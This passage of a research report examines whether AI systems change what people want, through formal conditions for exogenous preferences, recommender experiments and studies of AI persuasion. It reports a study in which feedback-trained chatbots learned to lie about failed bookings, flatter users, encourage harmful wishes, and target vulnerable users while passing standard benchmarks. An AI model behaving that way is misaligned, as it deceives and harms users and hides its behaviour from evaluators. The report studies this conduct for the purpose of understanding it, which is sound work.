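*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers turned the highest and lowest ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

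They used four kinds of conversation, each only one or two turns long:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned | What it had to change in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish | Nothing |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success, or discourage the trip | The user's beliefs |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the choice | To leave out the drawbacks | What the user did and then felt |
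| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views | Nothing |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the advice setting closely resembles Bob's case. There, the chatbot changes what the user does on one turn, and her resulting good mood raises her rating on the next. If θ includes emotions, the chatbot has changed θ and gained by it. In the therapy and political settings, it gains by working out what the user already wants to hear, and in the booking setting by deceiving her. The study is therefore strong evidence that training can teach a chatbot harmful ways to win approval, but weaker evidence that it teaches one to change preferences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the harmful choice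 always leads to a good experience.

In the therapy setting, they then made most users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave such encouragement only to them. It behaved appropriately with everyone else, because those users didn't reward harmful replies. Tests on average users would therefore miss the problem, and the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity.

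The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

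When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is poor evidence of intent. But an agent's incentive to influence the user depends only on which policies earn the most reward, whatever the agent intends.

The reward also came entirely from simulated users, and real people may respond differently. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give feedback that rewards harm.

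In exploratory runs, the researchers lengthened the horizon to as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. According to the argument about horizons, the extra steps should have made more kinds of influence possible and worthwhile. They attribute the result to unstable training, which suggests that their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon. Failing to find influence in training is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is absent. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues made their tests extremely simple, so that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

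## Conditions for treating a preference as exogenous

Observing a system during training cannot show that it has no incentive to influence people. But a system gains nothing by trying to change a preference that its actions can't affect. For such a preference, the fixed-parameter methods work unchanged, or with a small change if the preference changes on its own. The conditions for treating a preference as exogenous come partly from causal graphs and partly from economics, where the term has been used for longer.

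### No path from the policy to the preference

A preference θ can be treated as exogenous only if a causal graph of the period studied has no directed path from the policy to θ at any step. A directed path is one that follows every arrow forwards. The graph should include the policy, the actions, the reports, the person's surroundings and θ at every step.

A correlation between plays and tastes does not break this condition by itself. In December, a music service plays more carols and its listeners want more carols, because both respond to the calendar:

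plays ← calendar → θ

The path from the plays to θ is not directed, because it follows an arrow backwards. A personalised service also has a path from θ to its plays through the reports, but a path in that direction is harmless.

An exogenous preference can also change over time. Suppose a tenth of the remaining B-lovers become A-lovers every day whatever the service plays, perhaps because A is in fashion. After ten days, 65% of the original B-lovers have changed, the same share as after ten days of A in the influenceable version. Planning is simpler than in that version, where the service could gain by trying to convert a B-lover, because what it plays now has no effect on her taste. If the service can observe her taste each morning, it plays B for as long as she remains a B-lover, however many days are left.

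Whether a preference can be treated as exogenous depends on the period considered. A listener's taste may stay the same after one evening of jazz but change after two hundred. If the service keeps information about her between sessions, or its developers retrain it on her reactions, the relevant period is the whole time over which it learns from her or receives reward from her, not a single session. The answer also depends on which preference the system serves. The taste a listener had when she started using the service is exogenous, and learning about it is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, even if her later taste is easily influenced.

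### Three kinds of exogeneity in economics

Economists used the word "exogenous" for decades without agreeing on what it meant. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1983), in *Exogeneity*, proposed three definitions, each suited to a different use of a model. Engle and colleagues had complained in an earlier version that nobody seemed to have offered an unambiguous definition, and that this had confused the connection between exogeneity and causality.

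Their definitions concern a variable that a model takes as given while it explains something else. For the music service, let the model explain the report o and take the play a as given. The probability of one day's record then splits into two factors:

$$P(o_t, a_t \mid \text{history}) = P(o_t \mid a_t, \text{history};\, \lambda_1)\; P(a_t \mid \text{history};\, \lambda_2)$$

The parameters λ₁ describe how listeners respond, and λ₂ describe how the service chooses.

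The plays are *weakly exogenous* if everything the analyst wants to know depends on λ₁ alone and the value of λ₂ does not restrict λ₁. The analyst can then estimate θ from the first factor and ignore the second, just as the policy's factors cancelled out of Bayes' rule. Weak exogeneity fails if an editor picks songs using a hunch about the listener that is not recorded in the log, because her choices are then also evidence about θ.

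*Strong exogeneity* adds that past reports do not affect later plays. An analyst can then write down the future plays first and work out what they will do. A fixed radio schedule meets this condition, but a personalised service does not. Suppose an analyst expects a B-lover to hear ten days of A and forecasts a 65% chance that she converts. If the service in fact gives up on A after her first dislike, her chance of converting is

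$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.27 + 0.27^2 + \dots) \approx 0.14$$

because she gets another day of A without having converted only if she liked the last one, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

*Super exogeneity* requires weak exogeneity and also that λ₁ stays the same when the service changes how it chooses. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) applies the three concepts to government policy and draws implications for the Lucas critique, the warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another because people adjust. The service that had only played A faced the same problem, because its log had no data on how listeners react to A after ten days of B.

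| Use of the model | What the plays must satisfy | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating θ from a log | Weak exogeneity | An editor's unrecorded hunches |
| Forecasting θ under a planned series of plays | Strong exogeneity | A service that reacts to dislikes |
| Predicting the effect of a new policy | Super exogeneity | A response model that leaves out conversion |

If θ itself is exogenous in the causal sense, forecasting it doesn't require forecasting the plays, and a new policy doesn't change its course. This differs from super exogeneity, which a model that includes the correct conversion rate can satisfy even when the preference is influenceable, because the rate holds under any policy.

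Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, gives the economists' strongest concept a causal reading. He writes do(x) for setting x by intervention, as opposed to observing it, and argues that x is super exogenous for y when

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x)$$

In words, an experiment would give the same answer as the log. The corresponding condition for an exogenous preference is that intervening on the plays makes no difference to it:

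$$P(\theta_t \mid do(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})) \text{ is the same for every series of plays}$$

In the influenceable music example, with an even prior, 83% of listeners are A-lovers after ten days of A and 50% after ten days of B. If the service had assigned the plays at random, it could measure this effect correctly from its log and Pearl's equation would hold, but the second condition would still fail.

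Pearl also objects to definitions that mention only probabilities. Suppose a log records whether the service played A or B and whether the listener liked it. Four joint probabilities describe the log completely, and the chance of playing A and the chance of a like after A are both calculated from them. If exogeneity requires these two factors to share no parameters, nothing is exogenous. But the same log can be described by the chance of playing A and the chances of a like after A and after B. The factors then share no parameters, so everything is exogenous. Pearl finds it inconceivable that the concept should depend so heavily on notation.

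This example counts more against the textbook wording he quotes than against Engle and colleagues, who require only that the model can be written in some way that separates the two factors. He argues more broadly that a joint distribution carries no causal information, even when it is known exactly. Logged plays and likes, however many, therefore cannot establish that a preference is exogenous without a causal assumption or an experiment.

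### How wrong a frozen model can be

Few preferences are completely unaffected by the learner's actions, so it helps to know how much error a small influence causes. The bound below is this report's own, though its proof method is standard.

Let T be the true transition of the state and the preference θ, and let T⁰ be the transition in a *frozen model*, where θ either stays fixed or changes in the same way regardless of the action. The *total variation* distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that this distance between T and T⁰ is at most ε for every state, preference and action, that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that people report in the same way in both models.

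1. Run the same policy in both models side by side. If two distributions are within ε of each other, one can simulate them together so that they give different outcomes with probability at most ε.
2. While the two runs agree, the policy receives the same reports and chooses the same actions, so the rewards are equal.
3. Before step t there have been t − 1 transitions. The runs have therefore parted with probability at most (t − 1)ε, and the expected rewards at step t differ by at most that much.
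4. Add up the differences over H steps:

$$|V(\pi) - V^0(\pi)| \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} (t-1)\,\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}$$

Here V is the policy's true expected total reward and V⁰ is the frozen model's estimate of it.

Planning with the frozen model yields a policy whose true value is at most twice the bound below that of the best policy. The model may underestimate the best policy's value by up to the bound and overestimate another policy's value by up to the bound. Because the planner selects the policy with the highest estimated value, the two errors can add up.

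With ε = 0.001 and H = 20, the bound is 0.19 out of a possible 20. With H = 1,000, it is about 500 out of a possible 1,000, which is too loose to be informative. In the music example, each play has a 0.1 probability of converting the listener, so the bound for ten days is 4.5 out of a possible 10. The actual error for a B-lover who hears ten days of A is about 2.1, because a frozen model predicts 3 likes and the true expected number is 5.1. The bound is loose here because a conversion changes the expected reward by 0.6 instead of 1, and because a listener converts at most once.

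Dividing by H gives an average error of at most ε(H − 1)/2 per step. To keep that below 0.01, ε(H − 1) must be below 0.02, so the system may change at most about 2% of people over the whole period. This total is much easier to check than the change per step. Suppose people are randomly assigned to two groups, the shares are near a half, and a difference has to be two standard errors to count as detected. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points after one step then takes about two million people per group, while detecting 2 points after twenty steps takes about 5,000 per group. However, if the system turns as many people towards jazz as away from it, the shares stay equal and the comparison misses both changes.

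The bound covers reward as scored at the time, but not harm to the person. With ε = 0.001, a twenty-step service used by a million people could change the preference of about 20,000 of them while the frozen model's estimate of reward stayed accurate to within 1%. Some of them might regard the change as a disaster, and its effects might last for years after the twenty steps. The bound also does not cover a system that learns by trial and error, which can get more reward by changing preferences even if it does not model those changes. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with a single static reward function still scores each step by the preferences of some version of the person. If that version is left unspecified, the details of the system's training determine which one is used.

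### Preferences that react to play

The frozen model assumes that the learner has little influence on the preference. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove what a learner can achieve when preferences can change by any amount, provided that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins.

One version of the assistance game lasts T rounds. In each round the human acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The preference can differ in every round, but the sequence θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾ cannot depend on what either player does. This is called the *oblivious* setting, and it is a strict version of an exogenous preference that changes over time.

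The measure of success is *assistance regret*, the gap between what the players earned and a set fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence. For the fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the algorithms keep regret over T rounds growing no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. After 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.1 per round. If the players agree beforehand on a codebook that lets the human tell the assistant which policy to adopt, regret grows like √T, or about 0.01 per round. No efficient algorithm can do the same for a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

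The guarantees no longer hold if preferences can react to the players' behavior. The proof uses a game in which the assistant has to name the human's preference. The human's action earns nothing and serves only as a signal. For example, there might be three preferences (jazz, folk and opera) and two signals (a nod and a shrug). Each round, an adversary picks the preference, knowing everything both players did in earlier rounds and the probability of each action they might take next, but not how their random choices will turn out.

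However the players randomise, the adversary can find a preference that the assistant names correctly at most half the time. Suppose the assistant names both jazz and folk correctly more than half the time. Then after some signal it says "jazz" with probability above 1/2, and after some signal it says "folk" with probability above 1/2. These can't be the same signal, so one is the nod and the other is the shrug. After either one, the assistant says "opera" less than half the time, so the adversary picks opera.

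The players therefore earn at most T/2 on average. In hindsight, one of the three preferences came up in at most a third of the rounds. A fixed code that gave the other two a signal each would have earned at least 2T/3, so regret is at least

$$\frac{2T}{3} - \frac{T}{2} = \frac{T}{6}$$

With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the same argument gives regret of (N − 2)T/(2N), so regret per round does not fall as the players play more rounds.

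The guarantee compares the learner with 63% of the best score, while this lower bound compares it with the full best score. With three preferences, 63% of 2/3 is 0.42 per round, which is less than the 0.5 that the adversary allows, so the construction doesn't rule out reaching 63%. With five preferences and four signals, 63% of 4/5 is just over 0.5, and at that size and above, the construction rules out both goals.

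A human preference that reacts to an assistant is rarely this hostile. The adversary also relies on the two players randomising independently. If they shared a secret source of randomness, they could leave out a different preference at random each round and succeed with probability two-thirds whichever preference came up. The theorem means that no learner can have a guarantee covering every possible reaction, so a designer who wants a guarantee for influenceable preferences has to specify how they react. Regret also becomes a doubtful measure, because it compares the learner with what another policy would have earned on the same sequence of preferences, even though that policy would have produced a different sequence.

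### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose predictions change the data they predict. Its main results concern retraining, in which developers repeatedly deploy a model, collect the resulting data and fit a new model to that data.

Suppose a service sets the share m of jazz in a listener's mix. Each month it estimates from her skips how much jazz she wants, and makes that next month's share. Suppose also that the share she wants depends on what she has been hearing, and averages 0.2 + 0.5m. A service that starts at 20% moves to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, and approaches 40%. At 40%, the average share she wants equals the share she gets. Such a point is *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining the model on the data that result from its use returns the same model.

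*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out the standard condition, due to Perdomo and colleagues. Let k be the *sensitivity*, meaning how far the data move for each unit of change in the model. Let c measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and b how strongly its slope responds to changes in the model or the data. If

$$k < \frac{c}{b}$$

then retraining converges to a unique stable point, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. For squared error, c and b are equal, so k must be below 1. In the example k is 0.5 and the distance halves every month. If k were 1.2, the share would go from 20% to 44%, then 73%, and then the mix would be all jazz.

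If any of the assumptions fails, the theorem does not apply, and a stable point may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes such a case. Another would be a listener who wants 80% jazz when less than half of what she hears is jazz, and 20% otherwise. The service would alternate between 20% and 80% forever.

A stable model also need not be the best one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* contrasts stability with *performative optimality*, which means having the lowest loss on the data that the model itself brings about. Suppose that jazz makes the listener's wishes less predictable, so that they vary around their average with variance 0.1m. The expected squared error is then

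$$(0.2 + 0.5m - m)^2 + 0.1m$$

At the stable share of 40%, this is 0.04. At 20% it is 0.03, because the wishes vary less, even though the service is wrong about their average. Retraining never reaches this better point, because each round takes the latest data as given and fits its average.

"Best" here still refers to the accuracy of the service's predictions. There is no particular reason to think either share is what the listener would want on reflection. The stable point can also mislead a designer into thinking her preference is exogenous. Once the service reaches 40%, every month's data match the estimate, just as they would if she had always wanted 40% jazz. To distinguish the two cases, the designer would have to change the share and see whether her wishes followed.

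Real data usually mix changes that the model caused with changes it did not, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies this case. If a share α of the shift is exogenous, the condition weakens to (1 − α)k < c/b. With α = 0.25, even the listener with k = 1.2 gives a factor of 0.9, and retraining closes at least a tenth of the gap each month. But the exogenous part can also move the stable point, so the point may have moved again by the time the service reaches it.

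### A "true" preference beneath the clicks

Some designers assume exogeneity without naming it. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Begins with State*, want a video recommender to stop favouring whatever is already popular. They argue that what it knows about a user is a corrupted version of her real preference:

observed state = true preference + distortion from popularity

One method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise step by step, to recover the user's true preference, and a second component then uses that preference to choose videos. In a simulator built from real viewing data, removing noise from the user's state without changing the policy's design improved a measure of fair exposure by 88% on one dataset and lengthened interactions by 18.4%.

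In their equation, exposure affects the observed state but not the true preference θ, so it describes an action that changes only the report. If people also come to like what they keep seeing, exposure also changes θ, and removing its effects would remove some of what the user now enjoys. The opposite error is also possible, since good videos may become popular because people like them.

Lu and colleagues support their interpretation with a strong correlation between how often the platform showed a video and how much reward it earned. However, they measure exposure by the number of users who were offered the video and reward by the number who played it. When more users are offered a video, more will almost certainly play it, so the correlation is consistent with all of these explanations.

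The training does not separate users' preferences from popularity effects either. It starts from the observed state, adds random noise, and teaches the network to predict that noise. The network never receives a preference known to be free of popularity effects. The gains in the simulator support using the method to spread exposure more fairly, but they are weak evidence that it has found what users wanted before the platform influenced them.

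### A checklist and four cases

A designer can work through the conditions as questions about one particular preference.

1. How many steps does the system take over the whole period in which it learns from this person or earns reward from her?
2. Does any directed path lead from its actions to the preference, including through her beliefs, friends or surroundings?
3. If so, could the system change more than about 2% of people over that period?
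4. Will anyone retrain the system on data it has shaped, or use its log to predict what a different policy would do?
5. Could a rare change do serious harm that the reward does not record?

If the answer to the second question is no, the preference is exogenous, and the designer only has to decide whether it drifts. If there is a path but the remaining answers are all no, treating the preference as fixed is a reasonable approximation. Otherwise, the model needs a transition for θ that depends on the action. The table applies these rules to four cases. Its fourth column gives the largest ε that keeps the average error within 0.01 per step.

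| Case | Steps | Path from actions to θ | Largest tolerable ε | Treat the preference as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off translation request | 1 | None in time to matter | Any | Fixed |
| Dietary allergy, three meals a day for a year | 1,095 | None | Not needed | Exogenous, with rare changes |
| Daily news feed for a year | 365 | Likely | About 5 in 100,000 | Influenceable |
| Companion chatbot, 20 replies a day for a year | 7,300 | Very likely | About 3 in a million | Influenceable |

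Suppose a user pastes in a letter from her landlord and asks the system to translate it into Portuguese. The relevant θ is how formal and literal she wants the translation to be. The interaction has only one step, so H(H − 1)/2 is zero and the frozen model makes no error, however persuadable she is. The system may still have to ask whether she wants the formal "you", but that is ordinary inference about a fixed θ. θ could no longer be treated as fixed if she used the same translator for every letter over several years and came to prefer its style.

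Suppose a recipe assistant has a user who is allergic to peanuts. Her wish to avoid them depends on her immune system, which recipe suggestions don't affect. That wish can still change, since some children outgrow allergies, so the assistant should ask again from time to time rather than infer from a few clicks on satay recipes that the allergy has gone. If the assistant persuaded her that the allergy was imaginary, it would change θ on the wide reading, which includes beliefs. On either reading, it might also kill her. The designer needs to prevent this, and can do so by forbidding the assistant to dispute the allergy. The assistant may well change the same user's taste for chilli by suggesting hotter dishes every week, so the checklist has to be applied separately to each preference, even for one person.

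For a news feed, θ covers the topics and viewpoints that a reader values. Articles can change these directly, or by changing what she believes and whom she argues with. Elections and wars also change them, so some of the change is exogenous and some is caused by the feed. The feed's developers retrain it on clicks that it helped to produce, so a stable estimate of her interests isn't evidence that she always had them. To justify treating readers' interests as exogenous, the publisher could give a random group an unpersonalised feed for a year and show that the two groups' interests end up within about 2 percentage points of each other. That would still leave the fifth question open, because a handful of readers drawn into a violent movement would barely change the group averages.

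A companion chatbot fails almost all the conditions for treating a preference as exogenous. Suppose θ describes what a lonely user wants from company: how much she confides, how much disagreement she can stand, and whether she would rather talk to people. Because the chatbot remembers her, its influence has to be considered over more than one session. Even with ε = 0.001 per reply, the bound over a year is about 27,000, which is uninformative because the largest possible reward is 7,300. The chatbot can also change θ indirectly by taking up evenings she might have spent with friends. Switching it off for a month as a comparison would itself be an intervention on someone who has come to depend on it, so the best baseline is a measurement from before she started. If she stops wanting to see her friends, her ratings of the chatbot may go up. A designer can still treat some parts of θ as fixed,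 such as her native language and peanut allergy, and keep the action-dependent transition for the parts that conversations can change.

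## Evidence on whether AI systems change what people want

Only studies of real people can show which preferences an AI system changes, because the designer of a simulation decides how the simulated users respond. Several large experiments have found that changing how a recommender or chatbot behaves changes what people do or how they answer questions. It is harder to show that the hidden preference θ has changed.

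### What a study has to show

To show that an AI system changes what people want, researchers need its actions to vary at random, or for a reason unrelated to the users, such as a fault that affected only some accounts. Ordinary logs from a personalised service don't qualify, because the service's actions depend on the user. Researchers also have to measure the outcome outside the system, since what a person clicks in a feed depends on what the feed contains. Finally, the difference has to last after the exposure ends, since a temporary difference may only reflect a mood.

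Even then, something other than the preference may have changed:

| What may have changed instead | How to tell it from a changed preference |
|---|---|
| A belief about the facts | Give both groups the same information, then compare them again |
| The report | Ask in other words, in another setting, some weeks later |
| The menu of options | Let both groups choose from the same options |
| The system's estimate of the person | Measure her choices where that system doesn't select the options |

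A change in what a system offers people can look like a change in what they want. Suppose a listener plays three in ten of the jazz tracks that a service offers her. If the service raises jazz from 10 to 40 of every 100 tracks it offers, her jazz plays rise from 3 to 12, even though she likes jazz no more than before.

The effect in the last row of the table is easier to overlook because it can persist. Suppose the music service gives a listener a 0.3 probability of being an A-lover. If it plans one day at a time, it plays B. A promotion then makes it play A once, and she likes it. The probability rises to 0.27/0.48 ≈ 0.56, which is above the threshold of 1/3, so the service plays A again the next day and for as long as she keeps liking it. If she is an A-lover, her chance of liking the day's music has risen from 0.3 to 0.9. A randomised trial of the promotion would show a lasting rise in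 plays of A and in likes, even though nobody's θ had changed.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms to get people to go to bed made them use the app more, especially late at night. This may be a case of an AI system changing what people want.

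The platform has over 400 million daily users. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, and she watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short clips in which they told viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. The recommender ranks videos by a score that depends on the user, the video and the context, including the time of day. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant b to the reminders' scores for users in the treatment group:

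$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in her feed, so it could add at most one clip per person.

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each, all of whom had used the app on the first day. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group.

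During the campaign week, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. Among those who saw one only because of the boost, night-time use rose by an estimated 93%. The difference in total use fell to between 0.8% and 1.0% for the next six weeks and then disappeared. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

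The basic effect looks solid. Treatment made no difference to people who never opened the app in the small hours, or to the time people spent on live streams, which the boost did not cover. The standard errors appear to treat each user's eight days as independent, which would make them too small. But even if a user's days were perfectly correlated, the errors would grow only by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8, and the effect on total use would still be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Users affecting one another probably made the estimated effect too small, because the recommender learns from everyone's behaviour and some of what it learned from the treatment group may have reached the control group.

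### Did the users change, or only the recommender?

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content and rarely showed them any, so those people had few chances to correct the estimate. They call this an *inaction zone*, where ordinary feedback is too weak to make the system revise its policy. The reminders produced stronger feedback, the recommender updated its estimates, and the improved feed kept people watching after the boost had ended. In the terms used here, the campaign revealed θ.

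To test this, they split what people watched into two factors:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of recommendations played}$$

The first factor describes which videos were recommended, and the second describes how people responded to them. People became more willing to watch almost every category of video, but the increase was not significantly larger in categories related to celebrities (p = 0.23). If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, it should have been larger there. The recommendations did shift towards celebrity-related categories (p < 0.001). Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had changed its policy and also got better at picking videos within each category.

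That reading is reasonable, but some details fit it poorly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04%, while games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. One would expect the category the campaign had promoted to gain more. The theory also predicts that the recommender learns most about people it had previously shown a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

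The feed could also have changed because people were staying up later. The score depends on the time of day, so someone still scrolling at 3 a.m. may get more games and less news, even if the recommender has learned nothing new about her. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would have repeated people's existing viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but a habit of using the app at a different hour might repeat those patterns and also reshape the feed.

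They also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a change in the users. The clips may have made people more attached to the platform and so more willing to watch whatever it offered. The lack of any effect on live streams counts against this, though not decisively.

The experiment had random assignment and an eight-week follow-up, but every outcome came from the platform's own logs. The data therefore measure how users behaved while the recommender was changing what it offered them. If the platform had shown both groups the same feed for a day after the campaign, it could have learned whether the treatment group still watched more. It could also have surveyed that group about whether they wanted to be awake.

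### Changing the feed without persuading anyone

A recommender's estimate of a user's tastes can change even when the user is an automated account with no tastes. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, created 8,600 automated accounts that replayed real people's viewing histories. They then had some of the accounts play news videos as well. Playing one news video multiplied the share of news in the recommendations by 1.27, and playing twenty multiplied it by 2.9.

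The researchers then tried the same thing with people. Volunteers kept a browser extension installed for four weeks. For one group, the extension played a news video every ten minutes in a hidden background tab during the second and third weeks. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third group got neither. The analysis covered the 1,188 of 2,142 recruits who had used YouTube enough during the study.

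| Group with background videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4, after the videos stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news made up 3.6% of viewing in the second and third weeks. The banner telling people why news was good for them had no detectable effect, so changing the recommender's information about them did more.

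A week after the videos stopped, these people were still watching about twice as much news, but the recommender was also still offering them more than twice as much. The viewing data alone therefore don't show that they had acquired a taste for news. The researchers did not measure how much people would watch if everyone had the same recommendations, so the experiment leaves open whether any interest in news would last without the larger supply. They also surveyed participants at the end of the third week and found no effect on political participation, factual beliefs, feelings about the parties or support for democratic norms.

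### Feeds and political opinions

Political experiments are more useful here because researchers usually survey opinions outside the platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

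About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, those assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed put:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
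- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification did not move, and neither did *affective polarisation*, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

If these were changes in θ, they would affect more than roughly 2% of people, the threshold at which a model that treats preferences as fixed stops being a safe approximation. But the survey questions mix values with beliefs. Someone who has seen many posts about crime may rank it higher because she thinks there is more of it, even though she cares about safety as much as before.

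Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and new users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. Those accounts still appear in a user's chronological feed after she switches the algorithm off. This lasting change in what she sees, which is partly the result of her own choices, could sustain a shift in opinion without the algorithm.

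This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured opinions at the end of the seven weeks and did not follow anyone afterwards. They infer persistence from the group that switched the algorithm off. That group also differed from the start, because people on the chronological feed had rejected the default.

The asymmetry may help explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 American election, a study replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. According to Gauthier and colleagues, that experiment tested only what happens when people leave an algorithm that may already have influenced them. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed changed people's feelings about the other party (affective polarisation), although switching feeds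 did not.

The best-known worry about YouTube is that its recommendations trap people in a bubble of similar views. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a replica of the site and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. In one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, while in the other group two of the four did. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

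The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals' choices became 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives' became 12 points more conservative. Choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in the recommendations is enough to explain both shifts.

Opinions hardly changed in these experiments, which could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had first seen a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The side taken by the first video did affect moderates' opinions, so the videos could persuade people, but one more like-minded recommendation out of four was apparently too small a change to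 matter.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which videos get steadily more extreme, by assigning people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found no substantial polarising effect. They surveyed opinions immediately after the session, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of years of daily viewing, as they acknowledge. It also provides little evidence about small groups who may be unusually easy to influence.

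### Arguments from a language model

A feed influences people mainly through what it selects, whereas a chatbot can argue with them directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

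People who talked to an AI moved about 14 points further towards the position it argued for than the control group did. Ordinary online workers shifted people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal and talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

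The researchers attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants also had little idea when they were being misled, as their sense that the other party had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

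So the conversations may have worked mostly by changing beliefs. Suppose a woman opposes a lower speed limit, hears that it would prevent many deaths, and comes to support it. On the narrow reading of θ, which leaves out beliefs, her preference has not changed. She still wants fewer deaths and short journeys, but now thinks the lower limit is worth the longer journeys. If the claim was false, correcting it should make her oppose the limit again. The experiments did not include such a correction, which would have helped to distinguish changes in belief from changes in preference.

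The same researchers did test persistence. In September 2026 they contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals once more, 5 to 10 months after their conversations:

| | Immediately afterwards | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

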